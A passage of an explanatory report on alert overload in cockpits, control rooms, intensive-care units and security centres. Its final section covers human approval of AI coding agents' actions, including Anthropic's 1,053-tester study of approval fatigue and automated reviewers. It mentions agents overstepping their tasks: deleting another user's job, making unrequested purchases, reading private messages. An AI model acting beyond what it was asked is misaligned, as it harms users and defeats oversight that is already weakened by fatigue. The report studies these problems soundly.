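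Neither judgement is based on a test. Airbus reproduced the damaged aircraft in a simulator in 2011, but it was studying how the aircraft handled, not how pilots responded to the messages. The crew were also able to spend more than an hour on procedures because the aircraft was controllable, the autopilot worked, the weather was good and there was plenty of fuel.

### Swissair Flight 111

A fire on board allows much less time. On 2 September 1998, the pilots of a Swissair MD-11 noticed an unusual smell in the cockpit about 53 minutes after leaving New York for Geneva. A fire was burning above the ceiling, and they diverted to Halifax because of the smoke. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB), in *Deficiencies in in-flight odour/smoke checklists* (2000), the crew lost control while manoeuvring to land and the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 229 people on board.

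The TSB estimated that the MD-11's smoke checklist could take 20 to 30 minutes to complete, according to accident findings reprinted by BAAA, an archive of aircraft accidents. Flight Safety Foundation (2001) gives 17 minutes as the average time that elapsed after an in-flight fire was detected. A crew that followed every step could therefore run out of time before finishing.

Skipping the checklist would not have got Flight 111 down safely. According to TSB findings quoted in *SR111 report released*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, from the first smell onwards there was not enough time to approach and land at Halifax. The TSB was concerned that a slow checklist can leave an overheating part powered long enough to start a fire or keep one going.

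Crews cannot treat every smell as a fire, because few turn out to be one. Burian and colleagues cite a count of smoke alerts from aircraft cargo holds between 1994 and 1999, in which false alerts outnumbered real ones by 200 to 1. An unnecessary emergency landing has its own dangers, such as an unfamiliar airport or injuries during the evacuation.

In 1993 the MD-11's manufacturer tried to simplify the choice of checklist by merging two in its operating manual, one for smoke from the air conditioning and one for smoke of unknown origin. The second already contained the steps of the first. According to the TSB's *SR 111 Investigation Report*, Swissair kept both because the checklist for unknown smoke cut off electrical power and air supplies to several systems, which made the aircraft harder to fly. Swissair wanted crews who were certain that the smoke came from the air conditioning to be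 able to avoid that.

Swissair also tried to fit each procedure on one page, so that pilots wouldn't have to turn the page in an emergency. For the checklist on smoke of unknown origin, this meant printing the notes in type smaller than the recommended size, which made the checklist harder to read.

After the accident, the TSB recommended that regulators require smoke checklists quick enough to limit the chance of a fire starting or continuing. Airbus combined three smoke procedures into one in 2002, and Boeing introduced a combined checklist across its airliners in 2007. The TSB closed its recommendation in 2023, based partly on what it called a cursory review of manufacturers' checklists. The review is evidence that the checklists have changed, but it does not establish how long crews now take to complete them.

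### Starting from the symptom

A checklist for smoke of unknown origin starts from something the crew can observe, so they don't have to find the cause first. The nuclear industry adopted this idea on a much larger scale after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape from the reactor. Amid a flood of alerts, the operators took a high water-level reading to mean the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

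Emergency procedures at the time were organised by cause. Operators had to decide what had broken, such as a pipe or a valve, and open the matching procedure. If they got the diagnosis wrong, following the procedure correctly could make things worse. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later had plants rewrite their procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms without knowing the cause.

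In reactors designed by Westinghouse, operators check six safety functions in a fixed order, starting with whether the nuclear reaction has stopped and whether water is cooling the core. A colour shows how badly each function is threatened, and a severe threat takes priority over whatever procedure the operators are following. Many faults can interrupt core cooling, but the operators can start restoring it before they know which one has occurred.

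Plant operators who can identify a fault, such as a leaking tube in a steam generator, still use a procedure written for it, which usually leads to a quicker and less disruptive recovery. The checks on the safety functions continue in case the diagnosis is wrong. Swissair kept its air-conditioning checklist for a similar reason, but its pilots had to be completely certain of the cause before using it.

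The argument for symptom-based procedures comes mostly from what went wrong at Three Mile Island. Serious reactor accidents are too rare to usefully compare accident rates before and after plants adopted these procedures. In a 1994 simulator study for the regulator, Emilie Roth, Randall Mumaw and Philip Lewis filmed crews from two plants dealing with difficult emergencies. The crews had symptom-based procedures, but they sometimes had to work out for themselves what was happening and plan ahead because the procedures did not fully cover the situation.

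Procedures based on symptoms also work only if operators have instruments that show those symptoms. When the 2011 tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, the loss of power left operators without many of the readings that such procedures require.

### Showing what the aircraft can still do

Most cockpit procedures still start from the part that failed. Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2003) observed in *Emergency and Abnormal Situations* that these procedures generally focus on the aircraft's systems rather than on the situation as a whole. The pilots have to work out what the failures mean for the rest of the flight.

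Mumaw and Feary (2017), in *Aircraft Capability Management*, propose giving much of that work to software that would translate failed components into a description of what the aircraft can still do. They argue that pilots reason poorly about systems they don't fully understand, and that newer aircraft will make such reasoning harder. The crew would see whether the aircraft could stop on a particular runway, instead of piecing together the effects of faults in the brakes, spoilers and hydraulics.

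Qantas Flight 32 supports the idea, though a single flight is not a proper test of it. After spending more than half an hour on dozens of procedures, the crew still had to assemble this picture themselves from the system pages, handling tests and a landing distance calculation.

The landing calculation also shows how such software can go wrong. The aircraft's landing program multiplied the normal stopping distance by a factor for each failed system and added a safety margin for differences in pilots' technique. It applied this margin once per failure at or below the maximum landing weight, but only once in total above that weight. With a hypothetical margin of 10 per cent, nine failures would multiply the distance by about 2.4 in the first case and 1.1 in the second, before counting the factors for the failures themselves.

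The pilots entered nine failures and the maximum landing weight, and the program found no landing distance that would fit the runway. They tried again with the aircraft's real weight, which was about 41 tonnes higher, and the program calculated that the aircraft could stop with 100 metres to spare. If the crew had accepted the first result, they might have stayed in the air with a leaking wing while they looked for a longer runway.

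They relied on the second result and landed, stopping about 150 metres from the end of the 4,000-metre runway. They did not brake at full force the whole time, and Airbus later calculated that with maximum braking the aircraft would have needed only 2,300 metres. In October 2011 Airbus released new software that gave consistent results at any landing weight.

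## Sustained alert load in control rooms, hospitals and security centres

The crew of Qantas Flight 32 spent about 50 minutes working through the procedures for their alerts and landed within two hours of the first alert. Refinery operators, intensive care nurses and security analysts, by contrast, receive alerts on every shift. Few of these alerts are hard to handle individually, so the difficulty is keeping up with them.

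### Why delay rises steeply near capacity

An operator's load is the rate at which alerts arrive multiplied by the average time it takes to handle one. Someone who receives 25 alerts an hour and spends two minutes on each is busy for 50 minutes of every hour. Alerts arrive unevenly, so some have to wait despite the ten spare minutes. If three come together, the third waits four minutes while the operator deals with the other two, and any that arrive in the meantime wait behind it.

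The simplest queueing model gives the average wait. If *s* is the average handling time and *u* is the share of time the operator is busy, then

average wait = *s* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

At 25 alerts an hour, *u* is five-sixths and the average wait is 2 × 5 = 10 minutes.

| Alerts an hour | Time busy | Average wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 min | 0.5 |
| 20 | 67% | 4 min | 1.3 |
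| 25 | 83% | 10 min | 4 |
| 28 | 93% | 28 min | 13 |
| 29 | 97% | 58 min | 28 |

Increasing the load from 25 alerts an hour to 28 nearly triples the wait. A queue that builds up by chance can shrink only during the operator's spare time, which falls from ten minutes an hour to four. At 30 alerts an hour, the operator has no spare time and the queue keeps growing.

Waits also grow when each alert takes longer to handle. If the 25 alerts become slightly harder to interpret and take 2.2 minutes each, the average wait rises from 10 minutes to 24. A manager who tracks only the number of alerts would miss this increase.

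The model assumes a single operator who handles alerts in order of arrival and never tires or abandons an alert. It also assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that most take little time to handle but a few take very long. If every alert took exactly two minutes, the waits would be half as long.

Real operators can take urgent alerts first. Suppose one alert in ten is urgent, and the operator always finishes the current alert before taking any waiting urgent ones, then the rest. At 28 alerts an hour, urgent alerts wait about 2 minutes on average and the others about 31. This works only if the system labels urgency correctly. Operators under pressure also hurry, or close alerts without reading them, so an overloaded control room may have no visible queue.

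An operator's capacity also varies, and it often falls when it is most needed. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, describe a submarine technician who watches for network intrusions alongside other duties. They argue that the technician is busiest when the submarine is at or near the surface with many other vessels around, which is also when an intrusion would do the most damage. They propose a design but have not yet tested it on crews.

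Bursts cause the largest departure from the model, because a single fault can set off many alerts. Suppose an operator who normally receives 15 alerts an hour gets 100 more at once, which adds less than 1 per cent to the month's total. Handling those 100 alone would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, but the usual alerts keep coming, so clearing the backlog takes 6 hours and 40 minutes.

### Three Mile Island and Milford Haven

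The accident at Three Mile Island began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the President's Commission that investigated reported more than 100 alerts in the first few minutes. The huge control panel had hundreds of alerts and no system for suppressing unimportant ones, and some key indicators were out of the operators' sight. According to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the local campaign group TMIA, the operator Craig Faust testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it gave no useful information.

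The stuck valve let water out for about 2 hours and 20 minutes before someone closed a backup valve on the same line. One person spending two minutes on each alert would have needed longer than that to get through 100 of them. The printer that logged the alerts was too slow to keep up, and at one point it was more than two and a half hours behind events.

A shift supervisor testified that even before the accident, the control room had never had fewer than 52 alerts lit. The President's Commission listed this among the poor practices that management had permitted. These standing alerts did not add to the hourly rate, but they made a new light harder to notice. The technician in Conklin and colleagues' proposal would have a similar problem, because some of the submarine's alerts are present from installation and never clear.

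The alert flood at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, developed more slowly. On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several parts of the plant, and for about five hours the operators tried to keep it running. A valve that should have let liquid out of one vessel was shut. The liquid eventually reached the flare system, which is meant to burn off gas, and a pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alerts, or one every 2.4 seconds.

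In *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists the excessive number of alerts as one of the causes. It also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, and displays that gave no overview of the process.

At both sites, operators had a misleading reading of the valve position they most needed to know. The control system at Milford Haven indicated that the closed valve was open. At Three Mile Island, a panel light went out when the control system signalled the stuck valve to close, whether or not the valve had closed. With fewer alerts, the operators might have had time to notice that other readings were inconsistent with the valve indicator. But they would still have had to distrust an indicator that looked normal, so the accidents are weak evidence about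 how much harm the alert floods did.

### How many alerts are too many?

Plants usually take their limits from two documents. EEMUA 191 is a guide first published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, an industry body. ISA-18.2 is a standard that the International Society of Automation first issued in 2009. EEMUA 191 gives these judgements for a single operator:

| Period | Alerts | Judgement |
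|---|---|---|
| Normal running | More than 1 a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| Normal running | 1 every 2 minutes | Likely to be too demanding |
| Normal running | 1 every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Normal running | Fewer than 1 every 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | More than 100 | Definitely excessive |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
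| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |

ISA-18.2 considers about 150 alerts a day likely to be acceptable and about 300 the most an operator can manage. Under the standard, an alarm flood starts when at least 10 alerts arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below 5 in ten minutes. Even if the two operators at Milford Haven had shared the alerts equally, each would have received about 125 in ten minutes.

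These limits come mostly from the judgement of experienced engineers. EEMUA also drew on 1990s research for HSE in which Bransby and Jenkinson visited plants and asked operators about their alerts. Such research can establish what alert rate operators find tolerable, but not the rate at which they start to miss real problems.

Few experiments have varied the alert rate while keeping other conditions the same. Around 2010, Craig Harvey's group at Louisiana State University had students run a simulated pipeline with between 1 and 20 alerts in ten minutes. The students responded more slowly at 20 than at the lower rates. This is consistent with a limit somewhere above 10 alerts in ten minutes, at least for beginners in short sessions, but an experienced operator on a night shift might have a higher or lower limit.

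Handling time also matters, but a limit on the number of alerts does not account for it. An operator who spends two minutes on each alert reaches full capacity at one alert every two minutes, the rate that EEMUA 191 calls too demanding. In the chemical-plant experiments described earlier, participants with the least precise monitor received about two and a half alerts a minute, assuming containers always arrived at the pace of the first experiment. That rate is very likely unacceptable on EEMUA's scale. When these participants could check an alert in eight seconds, checking every one would have taken about 20 seconds of each minute, and they still decided correctly on 98 per cent of alerts.

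The limits are still useful as warning signs, because a plant can measure its alert rate automatically but would have to observe its operators to learn their handling times. Even if a plant meets the limits, its operators may not have time for every alert, especially if some require a long investigation.

### Alerts at the intensive-care bedside

Hospitals have counted alerts more thoroughly than any other workplace. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alert from the bedside monitors of five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients during the study. Of the 2,558,760 alerts the monitors issued, 381,560 were audible and the rest were text messages on a screen. Each occupied bed averaged 187 audible alerts a day, or about one every eight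 minutes.

A nurse looking after two such patients would hear an alert from them about every four minutes, day and night, plus alerts from neighbouring beds. Over a full day, this is more than the 300 alerts that ISA-18.2 gives as an operator's maximum, and the nurse also has other work to do.

This count covers only the monitors. Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, recorded 426 alerts during 40 hours in a coronary care unit, and nearly half of them (199) came from infusion pumps, ventilators and other equipment. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) reports that nurses often have several patients on such equipment and must choose between alerts that sound at the same time.

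Estimates of handling time are much poorer. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (2020) repeats an earlier figure that reacting to alerts takes 35 per cent of an intensive care nurse's working time. It also reports that a nurse reacts to 150 to 400 alerts per patient while on duty. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (2021) gives the same range but applies it to a whole day. For a nurse on a 12-hour shift, the first version implies twice as many alerts per hour as the second.

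Drew's team had four nurse scientists examine 12,671 alerts for six kinds of dangerous heart rhythm, using recordings from seven electrical views of each patient's heart. They classed 88.8 per cent as false. About a third of the alerts for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping, were false, compared with 97 per cent of those for an abnormally slow rhythm starting in the lower chambers.

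One patient set off 5,725 of these alerts, or 45 per cent. The heartbeat was faint in most of the ECG leads, so the software repeatedly raised alerts for a slowed or stopped heart, even though one of the other leads showed the heartbeat clearly. Without this patient, at least 80 per cent of the alerts would still have been false. But this patient's nurses faced far more alerts that month than their colleagues did, which an average per bed does not show.

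Another patient had a lasting irregular heartbeat at 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the hospital's limit of 130. The monitor issued an average of 211 alerts an hour over the patient's six-day stay, counting silent messages. Many of these were correct but gave the nurses no new information. Drew and colleagues point out that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and turned the alerts for the irregular rhythm into silent messages.

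True alerts for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, usually required no treatment either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device corrected each episode, only 12 of the 168 true alerts were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients, five of whom died. Waiting 30 seconds before issuing an alert would have eliminated 93 per cent of these true alerts, but staff would have lost half a minute in every cardiac arrest.

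The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, told them in 2013 that it had received reports of 98 harmful alert-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, and that 80 of the patients had died. Reporting was voluntary, so the true number was probably higher. In some events, staff had switched off an alert, but others had causes other than overload, including sounds too faint for staff to hear and monitoring systems that were inadequate or missing.

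### What security analysts mean by a false alert

Large organisations run security operations centres, where analysts watch computer networks for intrusions. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in such centres and interviewed 21 at seven centres, mostly in Britain. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently produced false alerts, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming.

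The 99 per cent in the title comes from one lead analyst's comment about the alerts at one centre, not from a measurement. The analyst added that staff still had to look at them. Other answers varied widely. One survey respondent said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said that 50 in 200 were legitimate.

In Alahmadi and colleagues' interviews, analysts blamed most of these "false" alerts on what one analyst called benign triggers. The detector correctly identifies what it was designed to find, but the activity has a legitimate business purpose. For example, a rule may flag computers running an outdated and vulnerable version of Java. The alert recurs because the company knowingly keeps that version for an old program that needs it.

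By the definitions used for cockpits, the Java alert is a nuisance alert rather than a false one. Some other alerts are harder to classify. One interviewee had a customer that apparently sold drop-down tables, and every sale set off an alert because "drop table" is also a command that attackers use to delete data. The detector had correctly found the words, but there was no attack. Whether a supplier counts this as a detector error depends on whether the alert is meant to report the words or the attack.

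The analyst has to investigate both kinds of alert, but the company needs a different remedy for each. Better detection could stop the alerts about table sales but not the Java alerts. To stop those, the detector would need a record of which old versions of Java the company had decided to accept. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that grouping the two kinds together makes the tools look worse than they are. They set out partly to explain why an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that security staff did not consider false alerts a significant problem.

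Some centres also have a reason to pass on doubtful alerts. Five of the seven centres worked for outside customers, and interviewees said that analysts were afraid of looking incompetent or incurring fines if they failed to report a real threat. One described colleagues raising many alerts with customers "to be on the safe side". This moves part of the load to the customer, who often knows more about the activity that triggered the alert but may not have anyone free to check it.

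The number of alerts also depends on where in the process they are counted. Nine of the 20 people in the survey said they received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day. Others, at large enterprises with fewer than 20 analysts, reported more than 100,000. At that volume, 20 analysts each working an eight-hour shift would have less than six seconds per alert. In practice, software combines many raw alerts into one before an analyst sees them, and increasingly it also makes the initial assessment.

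Larger figures for security centres come mainly from suppliers. Conklin and colleagues repeat results published in 2023 by Vectra AI, which sells detection software. According to those results, teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67 per cent of them, and say that 83 per cent are false. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* reports similar complaints from a Vectra survey of hundreds of security professionals. The respondents were estimating, and Vectra has a commercial interest in the results. It is also unclear how teams could know that 83 per cent of the alerts were false if they had not dealt with two-thirds of them.

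A small field study provides a better measurement of analysts' judgement. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 security centre employees real alerts from their own centre and asked whether each indicated an actual security problem. The employees were correct in 83 per cent of cases but could rarely justify their decisions correctly.

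An analyst may recognise a familiar kind of harmless alert without being able to say what makes it harmless. This saves time when the queue is long, but the analyst could miss an attack that resembles the familiar kind. The study did not compare busy and quiet shifts, so it does not show whether overload makes these judgements worse.

### From the number of alerts to a missed event

Monitors and control systems log alerts automatically, so the counts from hospitals and plants are reliable. Researchers have much less evidence on whether a higher count causes people to miss real events. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) says that researchers lack evidence for the exact correlation between the number of alerts and alarm fatigue, and have not agreed on how to measure this fatigue.

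Much of the case for a link rests on individual incidents. Drew and colleagues describe a patient's death at a US hospital in 2010. Several low-heart-rate alerts preceded the cardiac arrest, and nobody on duty could recall hearing them. Federal investigators took this as a sign that alarm fatigue had contributed. That is plausible, but the staff might also have been out of earshot or busy with another patient.

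During the 2013 attack on the US retailer Target, a new detection tool issued an alert about the attackers' malware. The company's security centre in Bangalore passed the alert on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been sceptical of the tool, but can't say whether a shorter list of alerts would have changed the decision.

Conklin and colleagues write that the cry-wolf effect measurably slows responses to true events in hospitals, but the two studies they cite are weaker evidence than this wording suggests. Drew's team counted and classified alerts but did not time responses. The 2015 study by Bonafide's group, described earlier, measured response times but could not rule out other causes of delay.

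Surveys of nurses have not settled the question either. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital. Those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer. This is only weak evidence against a link between alert exposure and alarm fatigue, because days worked are a crude measure of exposure and the nurses who suffer most may have cut their hours or left.

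A more convincing test would vary the number of alerts while keeping the patients, staffing and share of real alerts similar, and record how often staff responded in time to a real emergency. This would be difficult because emergencies are rare. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop in timely responses from 95 to 85 per cent, researchers would need about 140 emergencies at each alert level. The San Francisco units had 12 cases of sustained ventricular tachycardia in a month across 77 beds, so collecting enough cases there to compare two alert levels would take nearly two years.

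## People who approve the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. Before some of these steps, it stops and displays an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse the proposed action. Software developers who work with agents therefore face a stream of interruptions similar to the alerts that security analysts receive. Security analysts receive an alert because a detector has found something, even if it turns out to be harmless, whereas approval prompts usually appear without a detector having found anything.

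### What an approval prompt shows

Much of the evidence concerns Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, its default setting, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, was to ask for approval before every file change and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that such prompts require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work.

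The kind of action triggers a prompt, whether or not there is any sign of danger. Running a project's tests and erasing its database are both commands, so both produce a prompt. In detector terms, the hit rate and the false-alert rate for commands are both 100 per cent, so the precision equals the base rate. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, one command prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command. Most of the log-in monitor's alerts were also false, but each one meant that a theft was much more likely than usual.

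A developer can hardly miss an approval prompt the way a pilot can miss a warning horn, because the agent waits for an answer. The difficulty is in understanding the prompt and choosing a response. Approving and refusing each take one keystroke, but only approval lets the work continue as planned.

A prompt usually shows the command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so the developer has to open the script to judge it. The paper also examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them, including 31 where the prompt was uninformative and 80 where the user had let the agent act without asking. Some of those users had accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

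A developer who understands a command may still not know whether it is safe. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computer cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A reviewer could see from the command that it would delete a job, but also had to know whose job it was.

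Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide whether to approve an agent's action. The practitioners considered how much the action could affect, how risky it was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. A command to delete a folder may be fine on a test machine but disastrous on a company's main server, and the approval prompt looks the same in both cases. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that people can intervene usefully only if they know enough about the system, can see what it is doing and have enough control to act before a small error spreads.

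### The 1,053-tester study

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on how often people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

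The testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic then ran the same commands past its automated reviewer, a model that judges an agent's proposed actions in place of a person. The reviewer blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. Anthropic reports the totals and the counts for the two kinds of disagreement between person and model, and the other figures are calculated from these by subtraction.

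| | Model blocked it | Model allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The programmer Simon Willison pointed out on his blog that the model would still have allowed 11 per cent of the commands. The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the model blocked but only 5 per cent of the ones it allowed. A tester checking everything the model allowed would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943.

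The testers also did worse as a session went on, blocking about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in the session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The usual explanation is approval fatigue, in which people who answer many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve.

Fatigue during the session can explain only a small part of the result. Testers who had seen few prompts already approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. If testers had kept blocking 17 per cent, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143. By that estimate, the decline in blocking accounts for about 36 of the 910 dangerous approvals, so limiting developers to short sessions would not prevent most of them.

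This doesn't rule out fatigue in a broader sense. Many testers may already have been in the habit of clicking "yes" after months of using agents or years of dismissing dialogue boxes in other software. Anthropic also does not say how many prompts count as "early". If an early command could come after a dozen harmless ones, some testers may already have stopped reading the prompts.

### How far to trust the result

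Anthropic sells the product that performed better in the comparison, and it published the result while announcing that the automated reviewer would become the default. It has not said what the dangerous commands were or how it chose them. A different set might have been easier for people or harder for the model. Sampling error is a minor concern because, with 1,053 testers, it is only about two percentage points either side of the 13.6 per cent.

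A more serious objection is that the testers were not working on their own projects. They had nothing to lose, whereas a developer who approves the deletion of a database at work may lose months of data. Some testers may have noticed the command and approved it because they assumed it could do no harm in a temporary environment. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The command also had nothing to do with the task, so it should have been easier to spot than one an overeager agent might really propose.

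The decline from 17 to 5 per cent needs particular caution because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people before and after 50 prompts. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised the command's position. If testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, and the command could come later in their sessions, the late group would contain more careless people and the rate would fall even if nobody grew tired.

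The published figures also leave out how many harmless commands the testers refused. Skinner and Giesbrecht's work implies that without that number, nobody can tell whether the late testers had become worse at recognising danger or just readier to approve everything. In real use, people refuse about 3 per cent of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at the same rate, their d′ was about 0.8, meaning they were slightly better than chance at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, and far worse than the detectors in the earlier examples.

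No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment yet. The nearest comparison is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a preregistered study in which 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

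On average, the 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested actions and refused about 6 per cent of the necessary ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

| | Anthropic | Yan, approval of every action |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,053 paid testers | 34 people from outside the software industry |
| Actions they should have blocked | 1 per session | 7 of 18 |
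| What the prompt showed | A command | A description in plain language |
| Share blocked | 13.6% | 59.6% |

The higher figure is consistent with the low-prevalence effect, because nearly two in five of the actions in Yan's study were unrequested. An unwanted purchase is also easier to recognise from "buy a $25 lounge pass" than a destructive command is from its code. The studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference matters.

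The two studies also count different things as failures. The commands in Anthropic's study were dangerous, while some of the unrequested actions in Yan's were only presumptuous. Thirty of Yan's 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have welcomed the call. Excluding that action raises the share blocked to about 68 per cent.

In a second group of 44 people, a model allowed eight of the necessary actions and sent the remaining ten actions, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant for approval. This raised the share of unrequested actions among the prompts from 39 to 70 per cent. Participants still blocked only 53.9 per cent of the unrequested actions, no more than the people who saw every action.

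The other 35 participants wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were prompted for most decisions, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Overall, this group blocked only 40 per cent of unrequested actions. The assignment was not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone, but the result suggests that people who are reluctant to decide in advance are not necessarily stricter when prompted.

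The participants who approved every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. At that pace, 100 prompts a day would take a developer 13 minutes. At one minute each, which is not long to open and read a script, they would take an hour and 40 minutes.

### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. In a March 2026 post, it put the figure at 93 per cent. Anthropic thinks the high rate suggests that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

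The 97 per cent approval rate is very weak evidence of carelessness by itself. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer who refused only those would approve 99.9 per cent of prompts, more than real users do. Someone who refused 3 per cent of prompts at random would match the users' rate but miss nearly every dangerous command. Catching all the dangerous commands instead of none would change the approval rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so you can't tell from the rate whether users catch them. A test with planted commands measures this, which is why the 1,053-tester study is more informative than millions of ordinary approvals.

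A refusal is also hard to interpret. A user may refuse a harmless command because it edits the wrong file or because there is a simpler way to fix the bug. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since these may reflect fatigue. A tool that stopped asking after such approvals would keep allowing actions that the user had approved only because they were tired.

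The rise from 93 to 97 per cent does not show that users have become less careful. Agents may have improved and proposed fewer actions that users wanted to refuse, or the two figures may cover different groups of users.

Both figures also cover only the prompts that people still see. Claude Code users can write rules that allow certain commands without a prompt, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written at least one. Many of these rules covered general-purpose programs such as Python, which can do almost anything on a computer, so they were practically as permissive as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, so nobody reviewed actions in advance, and the approval rate does not reflect this.

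When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 per cent of the time, 13 times as often as they refuse a single action. Anthropic treats this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely, which is plausible because a plan is in ordinary language, comes before the work starts and concerns what the user wants. But users also have more reason to reject plans, since most plans could be better and rejecting one may be the normal way to ask for changes, while most commands are fine as they are. To compare attention fairly, a researcher would have to plant equally serious faults in plans and commands and count how many of each users caught.

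### How developers say they supervise agents

Developers' accounts suggest that they put more care into plans and finished code than into an agent's individual actions. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four kinds of supervision. Developers set limits before giving an agent a task, worked out a plan with it, sometimes watched it as it ran, and reviewed what it produced.

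The developers studied by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched the agent as it worked. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning, and those who looked at its logs only glanced at them. One developer said of the agent's work on a task, "I don't care what it does in between." The researchers suspect that live monitoring seemed unnecessary because the developers had divided the work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly.

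Reviewing the result was hard too. The developers had not written the code, so even a small change to the size of some text could take a long time to work out. If they asked the agent to fix a mistake, they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. They relied on four shortcuts:

- They assumed that the agent had followed the plan, and checked the plan instead of the work.
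- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's summary of its changes, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when it used a programming language or software library they did not know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and not everyone used them all the time. One developer insisted on reading and approving every line of code for serious projects. The shortcuts may be sensible for finding bugs, which a team can still fix before release, but they offer much less protection against harmful actions. If an agent deletes files or uploads a password while producing a working program, the tests may all pass, and a later review can't prevent the damage. The approval prompt appears before the action, when the operator can still stop it.

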